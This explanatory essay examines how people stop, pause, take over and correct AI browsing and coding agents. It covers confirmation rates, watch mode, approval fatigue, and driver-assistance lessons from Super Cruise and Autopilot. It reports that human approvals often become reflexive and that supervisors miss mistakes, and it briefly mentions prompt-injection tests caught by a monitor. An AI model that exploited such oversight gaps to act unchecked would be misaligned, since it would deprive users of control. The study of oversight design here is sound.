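The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he gave the example of firm, level ground, which affords walking. An affordance depends on the animal as well as the surface, since a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them.

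Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988 with the book now called *The Design of Everyday Things*. He was mostly interested in the affordances that people perceive. Designers began calling any visible button an affordance, so Norman later proposed the word "signifier" for a sign that shows people where and how to act. A flat metal plate on a door is a signifier for pushing, even if the door is locked.

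The user's ability to halt an agent is the affordance, and the "Stop" button is the signifier. The takeover prompt that MacStories encountered on a frozen screen in ChatGPT's cloud browser was a signifier without an affordance, because the user could not take over.

Closing the task tab stops Gemini in Chrome, but someone who hasn't read Google's help page may not know that. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, closing the conversation leaves the agent running. A person who uses both products could easily leave one agent running or stop the other by accident.

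A control can also work while the display shows its effect incorrectly. In July 2026, OpenAI listed a known problem on iPhones and iPads in which a task could appear paused after the user had approved an action. Someone looking at that screen can't tell whether there is still time to change their mind.

### Five ways of stepping in

Products use words such as "stop" and "pause" loosely. The differences matter most when the agent is halfway through something.

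| Way of stepping in | What happens to a half-finished action | How the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No further steps run, but completed ones stand | The user makes a new request |
| Pause | The agent holds before its next step | The user presses "Resume" |
| Takeover | The user finishes or abandons it | The user hands the task back |
| Correction by message | It may finish before the agent reads the message | The agent carries on under the new instruction |
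| Undo | The action is already complete, and the user reverses it | The user or the agent starts again from the earlier state |

If the user of a shopping agent presses **Stop** while the model is still choosing its next click, the run can end before that click reaches the shop. If the program has just clicked "Pay", the shop has the order, and stopping the agent won't cancel it. When the model returns several actions at once, the program has to check for a stop between them, or the button will seem not to work until the batch is finished.

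The size of each action also affects when the user can step in. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that click and type with agents that send higher-level commands. A command combines many small steps, which is efficient and easier to log, but a single mistake then has wider effects. If an agent buys coffee by clicking, the user could stop it at the basket, the delivery page or the payment page. If it sends the whole order as one command, the user has only one chance to stop it. Clicking isn't automatically safer, though, since one click can confirm something destructive.

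Stopping the agent can also cause harm. For example, an agent might move a grocery delivery from Tuesday to Thursday by cancelling the first slot and then booking the second. If the user stops it between those steps, they have no delivery. The software could treat the two steps as a unit and book the new slot first. Otherwise, it should list what the agent had and hadn't done when it stopped.

**Takeover.** Handing control back is awkward in Chrome because the user has to look for a second control. They click "Take over task" on the shop's tab but return the task from the Gemini panel, with "Resume" or "Give back task".

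The agent may also have missed what the user did. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user was in control, which protected passwords. After regaining control, it tried to continue from where it had left off, and sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time. If the user had removed the decaf in the meantime, an agent following its old plan might put it back. Before acting, the agent should look at the page again and tell the user what it thinks is left to do.

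Correcting the agent by message suits a user who wants it to carry on but do something differently. But the agent won't act on a message such as "whole beans, please" until the model next reads its input, and by then the agent may have bought ground coffee. A pause control beside the message box would let the user pause the agent before writing the correction.

**Undo** is the only one of the five that doesn't require the user to be quick, but whether it's possible depends on the website. A shop may accept cancellations for an hour or not at all. Some email programs make sending briefly reversible by holding each message for a few seconds after the user presses "Send". An agent's software could likewise wait before it submits an order.

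### A race against the agent

Except for undo, stepping in works only if the user is faster than the agent:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the irreversible step

The time the user has to step in starts when the first sign of the mistake appears. In the household order, it runs from when the decaf enters the basket until the shop accepts the payment.

A made-up example shows how hard the race can be. Suppose the user is writing a report and glances at the agent at random moments, on average once every 30 seconds. After a glance, they need 4 seconds to understand the problem and press "Stop". The chance of catching the mistake is then:

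P = 1 − e^(−(w − r) / g)

Here w is the time between the first sign and the irreversible step, r is the 4 seconds the user needs to understand and act, and g is the average gap between glances. The user has to look during the first w − r seconds, and the term with e is the chance that they don't.

The user catches the mistake about 18% of the time with a 10-second window, of which only the first 6 seconds are useful, and about 85% of the time with a 60-second window. The table, also purely illustrative, varies the assumptions.

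| Window | Glances every 30 s, 4 s to respond | Glances every 10 s, 4 s to respond | Glances every 30 s, 9 s to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 58% | 93% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | over 99% | 82% |

The last column shows that taking five seconds longer to understand a problem hardly matters when the window is a minute long, but removes most of the user's chances to step in when it is ten seconds. A cue for fast-moving steps therefore has to be very easy to read, and the stop control has to be right next to it.

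Random glances leave some long gaps, so the user misses 15% of mistakes even with a 60-second window. A user who looked exactly every 30 seconds would catch all of those, but would still catch only 20% of mistakes with a 10-second window.

These figures overstate how well users would do. They hold only if every glance reveals the mistake, which a plain glow can't do, and the user responds correctly each time. People also miss subtle cues that are in plain view. Drivers who have to take back control from an automated car likewise have to notice and respond in time, but they have to do it faster.

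If the agent pauses before an irreversible step, such as at the payment page, the user has unlimited time to step in, whether they look every 30 seconds or come back after lunch. However, the agent loses time while it waits. A fixed delay is a compromise. Holding the order for 30 seconds would give the user in the first column a 58% chance of catching the mistake, and the agent would never be stuck for longer than that. That chance is too low for a payment, but it may be enough for an email that the user could follow with a correction.

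However, a pause helps only if the software recognises that the step is irreversible and the user then makes the right decision.

### Confirmations and watch mode in Operator

OpenAI published unusually specific figures about Operator, which used both a pause and a form of enforced watching. For OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), researchers gave the model, without its safeguards, 100 tasks of the kind they expected from users, such as purchases and email management. They found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

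- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

The medication reminder doesn't involve a race, because anyone can correct a calendar entry and may have days to do it. But nothing looks wrong until the user misses a dose, so that time is of little use without a sign of the mistake.

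OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask for confirmation before finalising an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model, which asked in 94% of these cases, including every financial transaction in the test.

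OpenAI estimated that confirmations had reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is optimistic, because the 92% measures how often the model asked, not whether users noticed what was wrong. If the model asks in 92% of cases and users spot the mistake half the time, confirmations prevent 46% of the mistakes. To prevent 90%, users would have to spot the mistake nearly every time the model asked.

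OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a watch mode that required users to supervise Operator on sensitive sites, including email and financial services. Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume it when they returned. This works like the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

Unlike a confirmation, watch mode let the agent keep acting while the user decided whether to step in. Users needed less time to notice a problem because they had to keep the page in front of them, but with a 10-second window and 4 seconds to respond, they still had to notice it within 6 seconds. The software could also detect only whether users were present, not whether they were paying attention. A person might have the mailbox open and a hand on the mouse while talking on the phone.

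Watch mode also gave some protection against attacks. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios and found one truly worrying case among the attacks that still succeeded. A separate monitoring system caught it, and watch mode provided a second line of defence.

Operator's successors kept the idea for a while. ChatGPT agent had a watch mode for certain sites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, that browser's agent paused on sensitive sites, such as financial institutions' sites, to make sure the user was watching.

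### What OpenAI's products do now

The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work relies on requests for confirmation rather than on the user watching it. ChatGPT should ask before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or similar commitment, such as a booking or payment. OpenAI describes no watch mode for the browser, and one would make little sense in a product meant to run while the user is away.

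Websites require a second layer of permission. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site. Users can instead let it check each address and ask only if the site seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to use a site doesn't cover important actions there.

When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could not sign in to websites or make payments, and a task that required either one stopped. It can now do both on supported sites, and it keeps the user signed in for later tasks until the session expires. Confirmations therefore have to prevent mistakes in signing in or paying that the early version could not make.

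With better models, fewer mistakes reach the confirmation step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in realistic browsing and office settings, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. The error rates from January 2025 are therefore not a good guide to current agents. There is still reason to stop before a payment, because even a model that rarely errs may not know that the user's preferences have changed.

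### How often people interrupt agents

Few companies have published data on how people step in during everyday use. The best comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It measures work in turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

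| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic, beginners approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt later, but with experience they start to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Shared vision cues should support this later style of supervision, because a user who no longer approves each step needs another way to notice problems.

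Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Most of these users wanted to redirect the agent rather than avert a disaster, so a product that offers only "Stop" makes them throw away work they would have kept.

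Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

These percentages may not apply to a shopping agent, because shoppers can't test an order the way programmers can test code before using it. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for each action, which may explain some of the difference between new and experienced users. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. The data don't measure how many interruptions came in time or how many mistakes led to no interruption.

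### The cost of too many stops

A pause gives the user time to step in before the agent acts, but pausing before every action may lead people to approve without checking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high rate is to be expected, but Anthropic suspected that many people were approving by reflex.

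An experiment supports that suspicion. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and stops the risky ones, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so also asking people to approve every command would have added almost no protection in this test.

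Anthropic ran this study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. People working on their own files might take more care. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it is a strong argument against asking often.

Pauses also slow the task down. In October 2026, the business publication Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic's study of its own staff found agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human reply. If an agent pauses at every page of the coffee order while the user finishes the report in another window, the order could take all afternoon.

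One remedy is to ask for permission up front. There is some evidence that people take such requests more seriously. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This gap suggests that users treat a plan as a real decision, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

However, the permissions users grant in advance tend to become too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Auto mode suspends the loosest rules while it runs. It also returns to manual approvals after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so people have to answer requests only after repeated blocks.

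Users also can't foresee everything when they start a task. In the household order, they could set a £40 spending limit, name the shop and rule out substitutes, and the program that carries out the clicks could enforce the first two. They couldn't approve the final basket, because it didn't exist yet. Permission up front is therefore a good replacement for the small stops along the way, but not for the stop at the payment page.

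Irreversible steps seem to be rare enough for this division to work. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of the activity was software engineering, so the share for shopping could be quite different. But a typical order also has many harmless steps and only one payment.

### What the EU AI Act requires

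Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to intervene, or to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

A button that halts the agent after it has cancelled one delivery slot but before it has booked another would interrupt it, but it is doubtful that the result would count as a "safe state". The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A cue such as a glow could help with monitoring, though the law doesn't prescribe any particular design.

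These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these uses, and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

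Ordering coffee isn't on the list, so Article 14 wouldn't cover an ordinary shopping agent. But it might cover the same agent if an employer used that agent to sort job applications. A company that sells a general-purpose agent can't always know how customers will use it, so there is a practical reason to build it from the start with a stop that leaves things in order.

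## What driver-assistance lights teach

The idea of a passive light that shows who is in control comes partly from cars. Shape of AI takes GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot as models, because both show drivers the state of the automation without distracting them. Researchers and regulators have studied such signals in cars for years, and Autopilot's record is poor.

Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial, automation. With Level 3, or conditional, automation, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. A person who writes a report while an agent shops acts like a Level 3 driver. Yet Google and Microsoft advise users to watch their agents closely, as a Level 2 driver must watch the road.

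### Super Cruise's light bar

Super Cruise lets people drive hands-free on compatible roads. Its main cue is a light bar at the top of the steering wheel. According to Chevrolet, a white icon in the driver display shows that the road and conditions are suitable, and the driver then presses a button on the wheel. OnStar's *Super Cruise Steering Wheel Light Bar Indicators* explains what the bar shows after that.

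| Light bar | Meaning | What the driver should do |
|---|---|---|
| Solid green | Super Cruise is steering | Keep watching the road; hands can come off the wheel |
| Pulsing blue | The driver is steering | Centre the car in its lane to hand steering back |
| Flashing green | First alert: the driver seems inattentive | Look at the road |
| Flashing red | Second alert | Take over the steering immediately |

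Every state of a driver-assistance light comes with an instruction. GM's *Super Cruise 101*, for instance, warns drivers not to let go of the wheel unless the light bar is green. A glow around a browser tab has no instruction, so the user has to guess whether it is safe to look away.

The lights also depend on an infrared camera on the steering column, which estimates whether the driver is paying attention, according to GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable*. If the driver looks away for too long, the bar flashes green and then red. During a red alert, the car also displays a message to take control and adds a signal that the driver can hear or feel. Shape of AI mentions the lights but not the camera. Without the camera, the bar could stay green even if the driver fell asleep.

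A GM service bulletin lists sunlight shining into the camera among the expected causes of attention alerts, so some alerts go to drivers who are watching the road. Another GM bulletin, for dealers whose customers have trouble cancelling a red alert, explains how to take control in a way that the system detects. Until the system detects it, the light can keep flashing even while the driver is holding the wheel.

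The light bar shows almost nothing about what the car has detected, though showing this is the second of Shape of AI's three goals. The driver display shows a little more about what the car is about to do, by lighting up the target lane during a lane change. According to GMC, a guideline in that lane is grey while the car looks for an opening and green once it starts to move. The driver can object during the grey stage, much as an agent's user could if the software outlined a button shortly before clicking it.

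### Tesla's alerts and mode confusion

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes its visual and audible alerts. If a driver tries to switch on Autosteer where it isn't available, the car alerts them and Autosteer stays off. If conditions get worse during a drive, the car may warn the driver, restrict its speed or tell the driver to intervene immediately. In the Model 3 and Model Y, the alert to pay attention appears on the centre screen, which is further from the driver's line of sight than a light on the wheel.

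A driver can miss an alert, but can also experience mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which state an automated system is in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion in airliner cockpits in the 1990s, where capable automation gave pilots too little feedback about what it was doing.

Suppose a driver using Autopilot nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole. Autosteer switches off, but cruise control keeps the car at speed. The driver may think the car is still steering while it drifts out of its lane. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), identifies 55 crashes that seem to fit this pattern. In 43 of them, the impact came less than five seconds after the driver moved the wheel. NHTSA inferred the drivers' beliefs from crash data, so some drivers may have known that Autosteer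 was off.

In NHTSA's tests, other carmakers' systems responded to the same nudge by suspending lane-keeping while the driver steered, then resuming it automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from steering.

Tesla later offered a setting in which the same nudge switches off both features. The car then slows, so the driver can feel the change without looking at a screen.

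Mode confusion can also happen with an agent. A user who changes the number of coffee bags in the basket might think the agent has paused when it is still clicking. An agent's glow therefore needs an equivalent of Super Cruise's blue light, such as a label that reads "You're in control. Agent paused." The agent also shouldn't be left partly on, no longer choosing products but still set to submit the order.

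### Experiments with takeover cues

Most takeover experiments use a simulator and a car with Level 3 automation. Participants do another task until the car reaches something it can't handle and a cue signals them to take over.

Sadeghian Borojeni, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Assisting drivers with ambient take-over requests in highly automated driving*, used lights in the driver's peripheral vision to signal that the driver should take over. When the lights also conveyed information about the situation, drivers reacted faster and had more time left before a collision, with no increase in workload. It made no difference whether the lights moved or stayed still. Matthews and colleagues had a similar result on computer screens, where readable clippings saved people time but plain coloured borders did not.

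A cue can also prepare people for a takeover request. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested this with 34 people, who each spent 20 minutes in a simulated automated car on a motorway at 70 mph while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog came and went, and thicker fog made the car's sensors less reliable. One group's dashboard showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, while the other group had no such display. At the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and seven seconds before impact the car asked the driver to take over.

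| Average result | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Closest approach to a collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The closest approach is the shortest time that remained before the car would have hit something. The difference in reaction time wasn't statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The heartbeat group therefore seems to have benefited mainly from knowing the traffic better before the request came. When the researchers froze the simulation, its members had correctly answered more questions about the surrounding traffic. They also moved about 22% of their viewing time away from the search task as the fog thickened.

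People who saw the heartbeat reported more effort and solved fewer search puzzles, even in clear weather. They spent about 12% of their time looking at it, even though the display turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

*Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) compared the heartbeat display with one designed for peripheral vision. The peripheral display required fewer glances and less effort, and it kept the benefits for driving. This is good evidence for ambient cues, at least when the information is as simple as a rising level of uncertainty. In a separate sorting task, people consistently ordered colour hues and animations from low to high uncertainty, so a change of colour can show a level as well as an on-off state.

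Such a signal would be harder for a shopping agent to produce. The heartbeat followed the fog's density, for which the simulator had an exact value, but software can't reliably detect that an agent has misunderstood the user.

Later studies vary how much time a takeover request gives drivers and which senses it uses. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gives drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) examines visual and tactile cues, with some participants wearing earplugs under headphones playing white noise. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants do a memory task and face nine takeovers, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation starts.

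Someone who has just had eight requests expects a ninth, so Kunze and colleagues used a single failure. But even one failure in 20 minutes is far more often than a real driver would encounter one, and participants had already practised emergency manoeuvres for at least half an hour. Simulator studies are a good way to compare cues for people who are ready to respond, but they can't show whether people still respond after months without a failure.

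### What happened with Autopilot

Crash investigations cover those months of ordinary use. NHTSA examined 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467 fall into three groups:

- In 211, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
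- In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer.

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 crashes in this group, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Kunze's participants touched the controls about two seconds after a request, so many of these drivers would probably have had time to start braking if they had been looking. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

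These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA concluded that the warnings did not adequately keep their attention on driving, and that the system for engaging drivers was too weak for automation that did so much.

The figures cover only crashes, so they leave out every driver who looked up in time. NHTSA couldn't establish an overall crash rate because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. Tesla did not agree with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update.

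Tesla's update enlarged the text of the attentiveness alert on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved it higher on the screen. The software also monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and drivers who were repeatedly inattentive could be suspended from using it for a week.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including nine collisions with something in the car's path and five after an unintended switch-off. NHTSA's testers found that covering the cabin camera did not change when the warnings began. The setting that addressed mode confusion was off by default in cars already on the road. The 20 crashes don't show whether the update made driving safer, because NHTSA was still asking Tesla how far the updated cars had travelled.

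Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on the cabin camera to check drivers' attention. According to Tesla's manual, as cited in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, this monitoring doesn't work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026.

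In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but they haven't confirmed that it was active. FSD is a separate and more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further US cases from federal records, though a record that a system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash.

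The problem extends beyond Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal collisions in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles. In a letter about the investigation, it listed alcohol and the limits of driver monitoring among the safety issues. Spotlight PA's *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026) quotes the board's chair as saying that drivers using automation are much more likely than others to focus on phones or infotainment screens.

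These crashes are strong evidence that a display backed by weak checks doesn't keep every driver attentive, even when the driver's own life is at risk. They don't directly test a display alone, because all of these cars also had checks. But removing the checks seems unlikely to have made the drivers more attentive.

### How far the comparison goes

An agent's user and a driver both supervise software that usually works, but differences between their situations affect what a cue can do.

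| | Driver assistance | Agent in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Check on attention | Camera or steering-wheel sensor | Usually none |
| Other activities | A dangerous distraction | The reason for using the agent |
| Where problems appear | Mostly on the road ahead | On any page, or in the agent's assumptions |
| Time to respond | Seconds | Unlimited, if the agent stops first |
| Effect of a sudden halt | Can cause a crash | Usually a delay |

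**Checking attention.** Some drivers fall asleep at motorway speed, so a shopper with £21 at stake is unlikely to keep watching a tab. Yet most agent cues look the same whether the user is watching, typing or out of the room. Operator's watch mode was the closest an agent product came to driver monitoring.

Filming the user's face would be excessive for a coffee order. The software can instead check whether the user has opened the agent's tab since an alert appeared and, if not, use a stronger signal. A sequence of alerts like GM's would therefore work without a camera.

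Carmakers may be tempted to weaken such alerts because customers find them annoying. According to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, Elon Musk has said a recent update makes the system "nag" drivers less.

**Recognising a problem.** The driving experiments probably overstate how much a glance helps an agent's user, because their participants rarely had to work out whether something was wrong. A distracted driver who looks up can easily see a stopped lorry and the need to brake. Someone who looks up from a report while an agent shops for them may not notice the wrong coffee in the basket, because ground coffee and whole beans come in similar bags.

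An agent can wait longer for a person than a car can. At 70 mph, a car covers about 220 metres in the seven seconds that a typical experiment gives a driver to take over. An agent at the payment page can wait until the next morning, so its cue doesn't have to bring back a distracted person within seconds, which is the hardest job of a car's warning light. Super Cruise's steady green and pulsing blue lights are therefore better models for an agent's glow than the system's flashing red light.

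An agent that waits for its user to reply can miss a deadline. A ticket site may hold seats for ten minutes, and an online auction closes on time whether or not the user has replied. The user then has limited time to respond, much like a driver, often without knowing it. A louder cue would help only if the user were close enough to notice it. The user would be safer deciding beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers.

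## Whether people who watch agents catch mistakes

Suppose the agent puts decaf in the basket by mistake. A shared vision cue helps only if five things then happen in order:

1. The user notices the cue.
2. The user looks at the shop's tab.
3. The user understands what the agent has done.
4. The user correctly judges that it is a mistake.
5. The user steps in before the agent pays.

The chance of catching the mistake is the product of the five:

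P(caught) = P(notices) × P(looks) × P(understands) × P(judges correctly) × P(steps in on time)

Each term is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones did. Even at 90% per link, the user catches only 59% of mistakes. Weak later links also limit the benefit of improving earlier ones. If people who look at the basket recognise and stop the mistake 40% of the time, six in ten mistakes would still get through even if everyone noticed the glow.

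A plain glow affects only the first two links, while labels and highlights can help with the third. The studies below mostly test what happens after that, with people whose job was to supervise an agent or check its work. Because these people had already looked, the results suggest an upper limit on what a better glow could achieve.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how people supervise an agent that encounters dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate users. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. Participants supervised by watching a recording of Operator's browser beside its written plan,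 letting the video run if they approved and skipping it if they disagreed.

Tang and colleagues write that people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks. But in their figures, supervisors did better in only 10 tasks, tied at 100% in four, and did worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so one person could shift a result by nine percentage points.

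The comparison also mixes the effect of supervision with that of the agent's own ability. In a separate test without supervisors, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. When participants supervised it, at least 91% of them avoided the manipulation in each of those 11 tasks, but far fewer did in the other five.

| Manipulation that made Operator stop and ask | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it supervising |
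|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pre-selected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to share personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors therefore did best on tasks where the agent didn't need their help. They still beat people working alone in four of these five tasks, partly because they were cautious. Many didn't work out what the manipulation was, but stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. That counted as a success in the experiment, but the same habit would also stop orders that were going well.

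Supervision also had drawbacks. Several participants described attentional tunnelling, which means focusing on one thing and overlooking everything around it. They considered only the product Operator had picked, or only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site later and realised that the bags might be too small.

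This is a problem for any cue that marks the agent's target. An outline around the chosen coffee makes that coffee easier to check, but it may draw attention away from the usual brand two rows below. A participant suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user decide, which would make the alternatives easier to see.

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed any manipulation. They said no 66% of the time when they supervised an agent and 59% of the time when they worked alone. With roughly 176 answers for each condition, chance could easily produce that gap, so the interviews are better evidence of tunnelling than these percentages.

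The split screen also overloaded people. Eight participants described switching between Operator's written plan and its browser, often missing actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Following the agent left them less attention for judging the website.

Because participants watched recordings, they couldn't redirect Operator and see it respond. They also used invented personal details and had no money at stake, so they may have been less careful than real shoppers. On the other hand, supervising was their only job, whereas someone writing a report while the agent worked would have seen much less of what it did.

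### Mistakes that look like success

The websites in that study were built to deceive, but an agent can also make a mistake on an ordinary task and return work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a required test, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake the test didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code.

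Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which Dissanayake and colleagues had a result. The researchers also traced where the others went unfixed.

| Stage reached | Number of tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The participant did some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
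| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop was between the first two rows, so inactivity did not cause most failures. People reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code, and neither was likely to expose the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but not by entering another ordinary charge.

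A glance at a shopping basket can fail in the same way. The user sees three items and a normal total but doesn't read the word that shows the mistake. This is another reason to mark products that differ from the last order. Some people will still misread the mark. In five of the programming tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it.

Participants also rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Seeing their results halfway through the study didn't make their confidence a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8),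 although some of that time went to repairing it.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who had used agents more did no better. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven. Shoppers may have an advantage over beginner programmers, because most people know their own taste in coffee better than a beginner knows Python.

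The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The study is more useful for showing where people miss mistakes than for predicting how often an agent's user will catch one.

### What a visible failure changes

Automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable, may explain some of the missed defects. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to take over when something fails.

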